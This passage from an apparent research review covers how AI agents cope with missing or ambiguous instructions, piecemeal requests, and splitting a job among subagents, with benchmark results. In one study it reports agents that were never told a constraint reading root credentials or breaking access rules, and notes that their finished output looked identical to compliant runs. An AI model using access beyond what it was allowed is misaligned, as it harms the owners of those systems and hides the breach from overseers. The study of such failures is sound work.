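Pu and colleagues call such a case a "new task". They apply the label when every attempt fails the original test and a language model judges that the attempts all reached the same answer and completed the task as written. Of 233 instructions they made by deleting information from TheAgentCompany tasks, 18 were new tasks. They discarded these because they wanted to study instructions that an agent can't complete without more information.

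These may be the most important cases for the question of splitting, though. "Delete inactive customers unless we owe them money" becomes a new task if it is shortened to "delete inactive customers." Dropping an exception leaves a complete sentence with no visible gap, so the agent has little reason to ask. The recovery rates in the table exclude such cases, and are probably higher than the agent would achieve on them. The figure of 18 in 233 doesn't measure how often they arise in practice, since a model chose which pieces to delete.

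Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring the problem, and they tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model on 48 tasks in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a full version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here also includes inputs such as data sources, which *LHAW* counts separately.

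The agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the full instruction.

| Instruction | Work completed | Completed within all constraints | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | Not reported | Not applicable |
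| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When a constraint was missing from the instruction, the agents finished the work as often as they did with the full instruction. They asked a question in about one run in twenty, and none of these runs succeeded. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 finished all three runs with the full instruction and all three without the constraint, but it read an account profile and a packet of root credentials only in the runs without the constraint.

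Checking the finished work may not reveal that an agent broke a rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same log-report task twelve times across two harnesses, six times with the full instruction and six times with an ambiguous constraint. The reports were identical to the byte, although the agent broke the access rules in five of the runs.

The zero may not carry over to most ordinary jobs, which contain fewer traps. Huang and colleagues deliberately put restricted tools within the agents' reach and scored the agents on rules they never saw. But the low rate of asking doesn't depend on the scoring, and it suggests that agents seldom look for an unstated limit when they can see how to finish the job.

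### Vague wording and outright omission

A splitter that lacks a detail can leave it out or use a vague phrase such as "the appropriate records". Vague phrases did more damage in *LHAW*, where Pu and colleagues tested all three methods of removal on TheAgentCompany tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. The agent succeeded on 29.6% of instructions after a deletion, 27.5% after a generic replacement and 19.2% after a vague one. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume confidently which file is meant, while a deletion may let it notice that something is missing and ask.

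This result comes from one model, tested on instructions made from 13 original tasks. The agent couldn't ask questions in these trials, so they can't confirm the part of the explanation about asking.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite: agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, for goals, context and constraints alike. But an agent that stopped to ask got no answer and usually failed the task, and agents asked far more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. In an estimate that assumes their questions were answered, agents did better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones (36.6% against 31.6%). They still did much worse with missing constraints than with ambiguous ones, because they hardly ever asked about missing constraints.

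The two studies are compatible if what matters is whether the agent can tell that information is missing and has somebody to ask. If an orchestrator doesn't know which copy of the database is live, writing "live copy unknown, ask before deleting" in the subtask would probably work better than writing "use the appropriate database".

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* left targets unclear and also varied how far an action could reach, across 69 families of tasks in which the environment and the correct safe action stayed fixed. In deployments of three coding agents, cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect, which suggests that agents can't be relied on to slow down when a step is dangerous.

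### Does planning expose uncertainty?

*LHAW* also includes a small test of whether planning makes an agent notice unclear terms. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the 85 TheAgentCompany instructions with four prompting styles, one of which told the agent to write an explicit plan first. The planning agent asked a question in 80% of trials, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent and 68% to 69% for the other two styles. When it asked, it averaged 2.5 questions, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary agent. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that planning reveals more uncertainty.

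The evidence is weak because it comes from one model and 13 original tasks, and the seven-point gap is small. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same ordinary agent on the same instructions has an asking rate of 87%, higher than the planner's.

The results by class are also discouraging. On outcome-critical instructions, where the agent needed to ask a question, the planner asked in 77% of trials and the ordinary agent in 74%. On benign instructions, where agents could work out the missing information, the rates were 88% and 58%. There are only 15 benign instructions, so this difference could be due to chance, but the planner seems to ask more often in general rather than to be better at recognizing which gaps matter. When allowed to ask, the planner solved 37% of all the instructions and the ordinary agent 40%.

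So planning may lead an agent to ask more questions, but this experiment gives little reason to think it improves understanding. The agent tested also plans for itself and keeps the request in its context, so the experiment doesn't test whether an orchestrator asks questions before it hands out subtasks.

### Which questions are worth asking

Agents can fail to ask about missing information. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), using standard planning puzzles in which the user has goals that the agent doesn't know about. Their opening example is a chatbot that immediately pays a customer's rent from a checking account and triggers overdraft fees, when the customer expected a credit card payment at the end of the month. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to name the user's goals, which does little to encourage questions.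 When the researchers had the models ask, results improved greatly in some of the puzzle domains.

Telling a model to ask for clarification isn't a complete solution. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. In *LHAW*, a language model that judged the agents' questions found a badly formed one in 97% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked anything, usually because GPT-5.2 had combined several questions into one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that extra questions can fill the context with irrelevant answers, which offsets any benefit of asking them.

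An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, classifies this separately from asking for clarification and from missing the problem. The requester can correct a stated assumption if she sees it before it causes harm. When a subagent states an assumption in its final message, the orchestrator receives it but may not pass it on to her.

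There is a standard way to define what a question is worth. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of question $a$ after conversation $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the result the agent produces, and $U(y)$ is how much the user values that result. The first term is the best result the agent can expect once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does. In the database clean-up, "Do we owe money to any of these customers?" has a high value because a yes would change which records the agent deletes, while "Should phone numbers have spaces in them?" has a low value.

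But the agent has to estimate this value from $h$. If nothing in its context suggests that the company might owe anyone money, it will probably never consider the possibility. A subagent that receives only the prompt for step 4 has no such hint.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose better questions. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and had the model question simulated users who might run out of patience. They rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details in its final description. They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, in which participants tried to reproduce a reference image. With the trained assistant, people got closer to the image while answering fewer questions and taking less time. It is encouraging that the result held with real people, although the study gave them a picture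 to reproduce instead of having them start from their own intent.

Other training results support the same conclusion. One agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it decides correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

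In *LHAW*, Sonnet 4.5 benefited less from asking questions when it asked fewer of them. It asked 266 questions over 300 trials when its prompt described a user waiting in a live session to answer, and 124, less than half as many, when the prompt described a busy executive. Its gain from asking, measured by partial credit, fell by about a third, from 25.6 points to 16.7.

### When the answer arrives

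The timing of an answer can matter as much as its content. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the *LHAW* instructions and supplied the missing information partway through the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. They timed this as a fraction of the number of actions the agent normally needs with the full instruction.

On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 80% of tasks when they had the goal from the start and 40% when they never received it. They solved 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through and 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. By 70%, receiving the goal no longer helped. Missing inputs lost their value more slowly, and supplying them halfway through still helped a little.

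These figures come from small samples (18 combinations of task and model for goals), and the pattern varies between collections. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. According to the paper's abstract, information that arrives after the midpoint is worse than none, but most of the detailed results don't support this.

When models were free to choose when to ask questions on TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. If a task like those in MCP-Atlas is missing its goal, asking at that point is too late to recover most of the benefit.

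Splitting could help or hurt when an instruction leaves out information. The best time for the planner to ask for it is before writing the subtasks, when no step has run. If nobody asks until the agent on step 4 does, three of the five steps are already complete, and the merge may have lost some of the refunds.

Some gaps, however, appear only during the work. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they can't find by inspecting the task at the start. It scores them on how many of these problems they raise and how many of their questions were necessary. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on that score improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of tasks. An orchestrator's opening questions can't cover gaps that appear later. In the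 retailer's case, the first sign of a problem might be the €140 in a customer's credit column, so the agent that reads that row needs a way to send the manager a question before it deletes anything.

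## Experiments that deliver a request piece by piece

A requester who leaves something out can supply it in a later message, and many people deliberately tell an assistant one thing at a time. In the experiments below, a single assistant usually keeps the whole conversation in its context. By the last message it has all the information that a complete request would have given it at the start, but it usually does worse. How much worse depends on the task, the model and whether the request changes along the way.

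### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for jobs such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They cut each one into pieces that held a single detail. One of the arithmetic problems became these five:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
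2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 of them.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the assistant often had several attempts.

As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those on the original wording, so splitting the requests lost little information. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models.

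Laban and colleagues also tried restating the pieces, using two OpenAI models and four of the six kinds of task:

| How the pieces arrive | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, uncut | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One per message, then all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

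The snowball problem shows what may be going on, though the replies in this example are invented. With all five pieces in one message, the problem is easy. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 8, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Suppose instead that the pieces arrive one at a time and the assistant answers after the fourth, before learning about melting. It says three hours. When the fifth piece arrives, the assistant adjusts its answer instead of starting again. It calculates that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting while Jay makes the replacements.

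If the user then restates all five pieces, the assistant has the complete problem in a single message again, but "three hours" and "4.2 hours" are still in its context, which seems to lower its accuracy. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given only the list and 76.6% when the restatement came at the end of a conversation, even though the conversation gave it extra attempts.

Unlike subtasks, these pieces are details of one request, and each new detail can change the whole answer. Laban and colleagues also tested two models on translating a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time. That job divides cleanly, and neither model did noticeably worse. Reformatting phone numbers in the database clean-up is probably like the translation, while deciding which customers to delete is more like the snowballs.

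### Early guesses

Laban and colleagues explain the loss roughly as follows. The assistant attempts a full answer before it has all the details, and fills the gaps with guesses. That answer then becomes part of its context, so the guesses are mixed in with what the user said. When a new detail arrives, the assistant tends to revise the old answer, and some of the guesses remain.

In the coding and arithmetic conversations, assistants that made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9% on average, compared with 64.4% for those that waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when an assistant answered, so some of this gap may come from differences between the problems. By the last attempt, answers had also grown 20% to 300% longer than answers to a complete instruction.

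In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They replayed the user's messages from finished conversations but replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", then had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, this raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller controlled set, the gain was 0.069 with the one-word replacement and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so the harm came from the content of the old replies and not merely their length.

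The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one of the changes improved the result. This figure probably overstates the effect, because they started from bad outcomes and made about six attempts on each, so some would have improved by chance. The small average gain in the full set suggests that an assistant's own replies are only part of the problem. But blanking old replies also removes any useful work they contain.

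### Newer models

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested several models newer than those in the 2025 study and found much smaller losses in some kinds of work when the user merely held back details. When two messages added details after the opening request, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 96% on arithmetic, from 80% to 76% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. On web research it fell from 65% to 46%.

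Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, also found a moderate loss. They split 750 questions that require chaining facts into pieces, and tested ten models in systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched using everything the user had said so far.

However, when Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on four of the original study's tasks in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, its average score fell by almost half. The number of pieces probably doesn't explain the difference, since Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got lost even when a request was split into just two. The opening message may matter more. Tack and colleagues' simulated user starts by stating the task and at least one condition, whereas opening with a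 question about when Jay will be ready leaves almost everything open. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies differ in other ways.

### Misunderstanding or unreliability?

Laban and colleagues describe the problem mainly as unreliability, meaning that the models could often do the task from the pieces, but not consistently. They ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16% when the request arrived in pieces, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

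Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is a mismatch between what users mean and what they say. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intent and $R$ the response. They write

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor on the right is how the model responds given each intent, and the second is how likely it is to infer that intent from the conversation. These correspond to the chance of carrying out a request and the chance of reading it correctly. Liu and colleagues think long conversations mostly make the model worse at inferring the intent.

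They regard an early guess as sensible, because training rewards a model for being helpful and penalizes evasive replies. The guess becomes a problem when the user doesn't correct it. Suppose the assistant tells the retailer's manager that it will treat customers without an order in 24 months as inactive, and her next message is about the export format. The assistant may take this as approval, even though she hasn't thought about the rule yet.

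Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to work from. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. The first rule in a sample of these rules is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies.

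| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper's 92.7% for GPT-5.2 is probably a mistake, since the four task scores it summarizes average about 91%. Ordinary ways of managing a conversation helped much less. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6% to 54.7% with a summary and to 56.5% with a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user.

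The results are good evidence that rewriting the request helps, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model can't solve the problem because the user has left necessary information out of the conversation. But in this benchmark the user has supplied every piece by the last message, and a mediator couldn't have recovered so much if the information had been missing. Liu and colleagues also say that the mediator learns a particular user's habits, but they tested it with simulated users who all behaved much the same way.

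The mediator also makes two changes together: it spells out the user's intent and removes the assistant's old guesses from the context. Its success therefore fits both explanations. To separate them, a researcher could tell the assistant exactly what the user wants while leaving the old conversation in place. Two studies of requests that change partway through did this.

### When the request changes

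Tack and colleagues turned existing test problems into conversations in which the user could add a detail, correct an earlier one, or switch to a related task that kept some of the same conditions. By the last message, the user's request always matched the original problem exactly, so the original test could score the final answer.

Switching tasks is the closest of these to a person giving one assistant a series of steps, and it lowered scores the most on arithmetic and database queries. After two switches, GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 87.5% on arithmetic and from 80% to 65% on database queries. Corrections alone lowered its scores by two or three points. On web research, however, holding back details lowered scores more than switching did.

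The researchers also asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each message in the arithmetic conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two added details and 96% with two corrections, but 82% with two switches to a different task.

The researchers then gave GPT 5.5 the correct current intent with every message of the database conversations. In conversations with task switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the original question came in one message. Telling the model what the user wanted therefore recovered 10 of the 15 percentage points lost.

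In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call intent drift, in which something the user has replaced or withdrawn still affects the result. Their simulated user might ask for one programming language and later choose another, or impose a condition and then drop it. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, gave fully correct answers 58% to 64% of the time when the final request came in one message, and 18% to 26% of the time in the conversations with the most changes.

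Conversation length explains little of this. In a control with the same number of turns, the user gave the final request at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.734 on this control, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the matching conversations in which the request changed.

### Compressing the history and folding it

Developers often deal with a long conversation by compressing it. Zhang and colleagues tried two systems that do this, Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two stages. They compared both with plain multi-turn execution, where the model simply has the conversation, and with a method of their own called state folding. All of these scores are for Qwen3.5-122B on the same 125 tasks:

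| What the model has before it answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conversation, compressed by Deep Agents | 0.354 |
| Plain conversation | 0.367 |
| Conversation, compressed by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| Conversation and folded state | 0.467 |
| Conversation and the true final request | 0.549 |
| Final request alone, in one message | 0.778 |

Compression neither helped nor hurt much. An accurate summary can still contain both an old requirement and its replacement, so the model has to work out which one applies.

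State folding does this before the model starts on the answer. After each user message, a tracker model updates a list of current requirements by adding, deleting or replacing items. It also deletes conclusions that depended on an item the user has changed. Suppose the retailer's manager first defines inactive as 24 months without an order and later says 36. The tracker should replace the number and discard the list of 6,000 customers that the assistant drew up under the old rule. A summary might keep that list because it looks like finished work. The system inserts the updated requirements just before the user's latest message, and a separate check can send an answer back if its format is wrong.

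State folding raised the mean score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Its advantage over a simpler reminder is less clear. In a separate run with similar computing budgets, the full system scored 0.428 and a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit may come from showing the model the current requirements again, by whatever method.

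The model scored higher still when given the true final request, which shows that the tracker made mistakes. But even with that request in its context, the model scored 0.229 less than it did on the single message, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. The old conversation seems to interfere with doing the task as well as with understanding the request.

Restating the request also helped in a test with live tools, where an agent placed orders and made bookings. The agent's partial-credit score was 0.697 when the user didn't change their mind, 0.594 when they did, and 0.720 when they restated the final request at the end. However, the agent completed 19% of the tasks in all three conditions, so the restatement helped with parts of tasks but didn't increase the number completed.

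Someone using a chat assistant can do something similar by hand. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. The user should read it first, because the assistant may have added its own guesses.

### Subagents have a different problem

A subagent with a fresh context may miss a condition, but it has none of the earlier replies that caused trouble in these experiments. The 39% drop is therefore not an estimate of what happens when an orchestrator divides a job, or evidence that one agent would do the job better. Most of the tests also require a single answer, so they can't show what happens when several workers each produce a part and the parts have to be combined.

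Liu and colleagues' mediator comes closest to an orchestrator's handoff, since it gives the assistant a newly written request in place of the conversation. This helped, but the mediator had the whole conversation to work from and passed on the whole job. An orchestrator writing the prompt for step 4 also has to decide which of the manager's conditions apply to that step.

Handa and Azad provide a hint that narrow instructions can reduce answer quality. Quality fell by 16.3% when their systems searched with only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% when they searched with all the messages so far. Six of the seven search methods lost more with the narrower query. Unlike a search tool, however, a subagent can sometimes ask what the rest of the conversation was about.

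The experiments do matter for the orchestrator, which may have a long conversation with the requester before it splits the request. Some of its early guesses may then end up in the subtasks.

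## The same task done whole and done in parts

The most direct way to test splitting is to give the same task to one agent and to a system that divides it, then compare the results. Researchers have done this for many kinds of work, and the effects range from large gains to large losses, depending largely on the task and on what the designer of the split knows about it. These studies provide less evidence about whether splitting helps a system understand a request, because nearly all of them state the task in full.

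Splitting tasks into parts is an older idea than today's agents. Least-to-most prompting, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2022, has a model list the simpler questions inside a hard one and answer them in order, using each answer to help with the next. Decomposed prompting, which Khot and colleagues published the same year, sends each subtask to a separate prompt written for that kind of work. ADaPT, published by Prasad and colleagues in 2023, has the model try a task first and splits it only if the attempt fails. These methods beat the ordinary prompting of their day, but the tests had fixed goals or known answers, so a model could score well without working out what somebody had left unsaid.

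### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest comparisons. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools and task prompts stayed the same across five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
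- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs subagents that can also message each other.

The centralized system is the closest match to the orchestrator in the database clean-up. These are average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent:

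| Benchmark | Single | Centralized | Change, centralized | Change, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | −1% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% | −3% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34% | 28% | −19% | +2% |
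| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | −50% | −70% |

The 70% loss comes from independent agents, which have no orchestrator to divide the job. With an orchestrator, the loss on the same benchmark was 50%, which is still severe.

Records of the runs suggest why the two extremes differ. In the financial work, one subagent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations, without waiting for each other. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. The centralized system split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although looking up a recipe takes one call and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

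The database clean-up includes both kinds of work. One agent could reformat phone numbers while another checks email addresses, but the deletion depends on how the merge turned out.

Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computing, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but probably matched them only loosely. Overall, the single agent and the centralized system succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), yet they report three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent. These results can't both be right if the two systems used the same number of tokens. If the centralized system used more, the comparison of success rates is biased in its favor.

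None of the six scores can show whether a system misunderstood the request. A system that misunderstands a task will usually fail it, but so will one that understands the task and makes a mistake. WorkBench comes closest. It compares the agent's actions with an expected sequence, so an unrequested deletion would count against the agent. But the expected sequence is based on the written task, so an agent wouldn't lose credit for ignoring a condition nobody wrote down.

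### What "error amplification" counts

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's records, of how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. They do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

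The paper also defines a measure based on failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{failure rate of the multi-agent system}}{\text{failure rate of the single agent}}$$

Averaged over all six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent agents 63.0%, and the centralized system 53.7%. The ratio to the single agent's failure rate is therefore about 1.2 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for the centralized system. The paper puts this measure at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems.

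Kim and colleagues also measured something more relevant to handoffs, which is how often agents fail to use a fact that the work has already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline and 8.3% in the centralized system. They credit the lower rate to the orchestrator combining results. So splitting a task doesn't always lose context, and an orchestrator that compares several reports may notice what one worker overlooked. But it can't notice a fact that never came up, such as the retailer's unpaid refunds.

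### Predicting when to split

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the arrangement. It explains about 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little.

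The full formula ranks arrangements better than it predicts scores, and it identifies the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. However, when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models doing web research, it wrongly selected the hybrid design for all three.

The formula also predicts that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The proposed reason is that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordinating several agents still adds work. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical interaction behind it is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

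### Automatic splits and an expert's split

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six frameworks that automatically design multi-agent systems against simple repeated sampling, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

The frameworks mostly did worse on four existing benchmarks, sometimes at ten times the cost. On software repairs with GPT-5, for example, the frameworks scored between 27.2% and 56.0%, while repeated sampling scored 57.1%. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where the best framework raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at about eleven times the cost.

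This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because many of the systems hardly split the task. In one framework, agents with different assigned roles agreed immediately in more than 90% of the GPT-5 cases examined. Another framework produced 14 final designs, and seven of them just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In such cases the audit compared repeated sampling with a more expensive form of repeated sampling.

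Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built a task that should be well suited to splitting into subtasks. Each of its 588 problems gives daily share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The system has to work out when each investor could have bought or sold one more holding to reach a target profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date.

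They also designed a system by hand for this task. One agent turns the question into a fixed form that lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profit and the price required. Ordinary code starts each agent, handles the investors in parallel and compares the final dates.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
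|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20.1% | 18.9% | 48.5% |
| Five answers and a vote | 22.1% | 26.1% | 57.0% |
| Expert's split | 22.6% | 36.1% | 96.5% |

The expert's system cost $555 to run with GPT-5, compared with $478 for repeated sampling, so extra spending doesn't explain the gain. The best automated framework reached about 63% with GPT-5 and cost $910.

### What the expert knew

The expert knew the form of every problem in advance. Each had investors, trades, a target and a rule for picking the winner, so one template fitted all 588. The expert also knew which calculations were independent and which facts each needed, and could therefore give the calculating agent a few prices instead of the full tables.

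An automated splitter has to work all of this out from the problem. *ReSo* (2025), which presents a multi-agent system for reasoning tasks, compared ways of producing the split. Splits written by people led to the highest accuracy. A small model trained on examples from the same domain produced better splits than GPT-4o did without such training, so a model can learn some of what the expert knows. *ReSo* scored the splits by the accuracy of the final answer, which again doesn't show whether an error came from misreading the question or from miscalculating.

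The expert also had code, rather than a language model, make the final comparison of dates. Correct code won't skip an investor or return the latest date instead of the earliest. Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't test one agent working alone with the same template and code, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 40-point gain came from dividing the work.

Shorter contexts may explain part of the difference, as Anchan and Sen suggest with their "attention tax". The problems averaged only about 4,300 tokens by the paper's count, though its description of the expert's system mentions inputs above 50,000. If the lower figure is right, shortening the context would have helped less, and the template, the code and the removal of irrelevant prices may have mattered more.

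The question was also unambiguous to the people who designed the split, because they had designed the task too. The system is scored on whether it names the right investor, and the question includes every condition needed to identify that investor. The retailer's orchestrator may not get such a complete request.

GPT-4o's result shows that even a good split has limits. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, the model kept making mistakes in retrieval and calculation, so it couldn't do the parts reliably either. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) appears to point the other way. It compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that shared the same model and tools, and found that the pair helped weaker models modestly, at a higher cost. The results are compatible if splitting helps most when a model can do the parts but not the whole. The 2026 paper compares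 success rates and costs, so it doesn't show whether the planner understood the tasks better than the single agent did.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) tests an extreme form of splitting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, used a separate subtask for each move and made no errors.

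For each subtask, the system gave the model the current state of the puzzle and called it several times to propose the next move. It accepted the first move to get $k$ votes ahead of any other, and did not count responses that showed signs of trouble.

Voting this way is very effective against random mistakes. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and there is only one wrong move to choose from. The chance that the right move wins is then

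$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ were 0.99, to take an invented value, a system that relied on single calls would make about 10,000 errors over the puzzle's million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes would reduce that to about one error on average, and requiring a lead of four would leave only about a 1% chance of any error. Small subtasks make voting practical because two calls can easily propose exactly the same move, whereas two complete million-move solutions would rarely match.

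Voting can't correct a mistake that every voter makes. If five copies of a model all interpret "inactive" as two years without an order, they will vote unanimously to delete the 85 customers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as a real system that broadly fits its theory of reliable agent networks. That theory covers missing messages but not confidently wrong ones, which are what a misread request produces.

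The puzzle also avoids the other difficulties of an open-ended request. Its rules define the goal completely, so there is no misread intent for a score based on correct moves to detect. Each handoff only has to pass on the positions of 20 disks. As Anchan and Sen note, the error rate per move stayed flat as the puzzle grew once each agent saw only what its step needed. However, nobody has a complete list of what each step of the database clean-up needs.

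MAKER shows that splitting a very long job can remove almost all execution errors when someone has already specified each step, but not that a model can write the specification.

### Serving a user during the work

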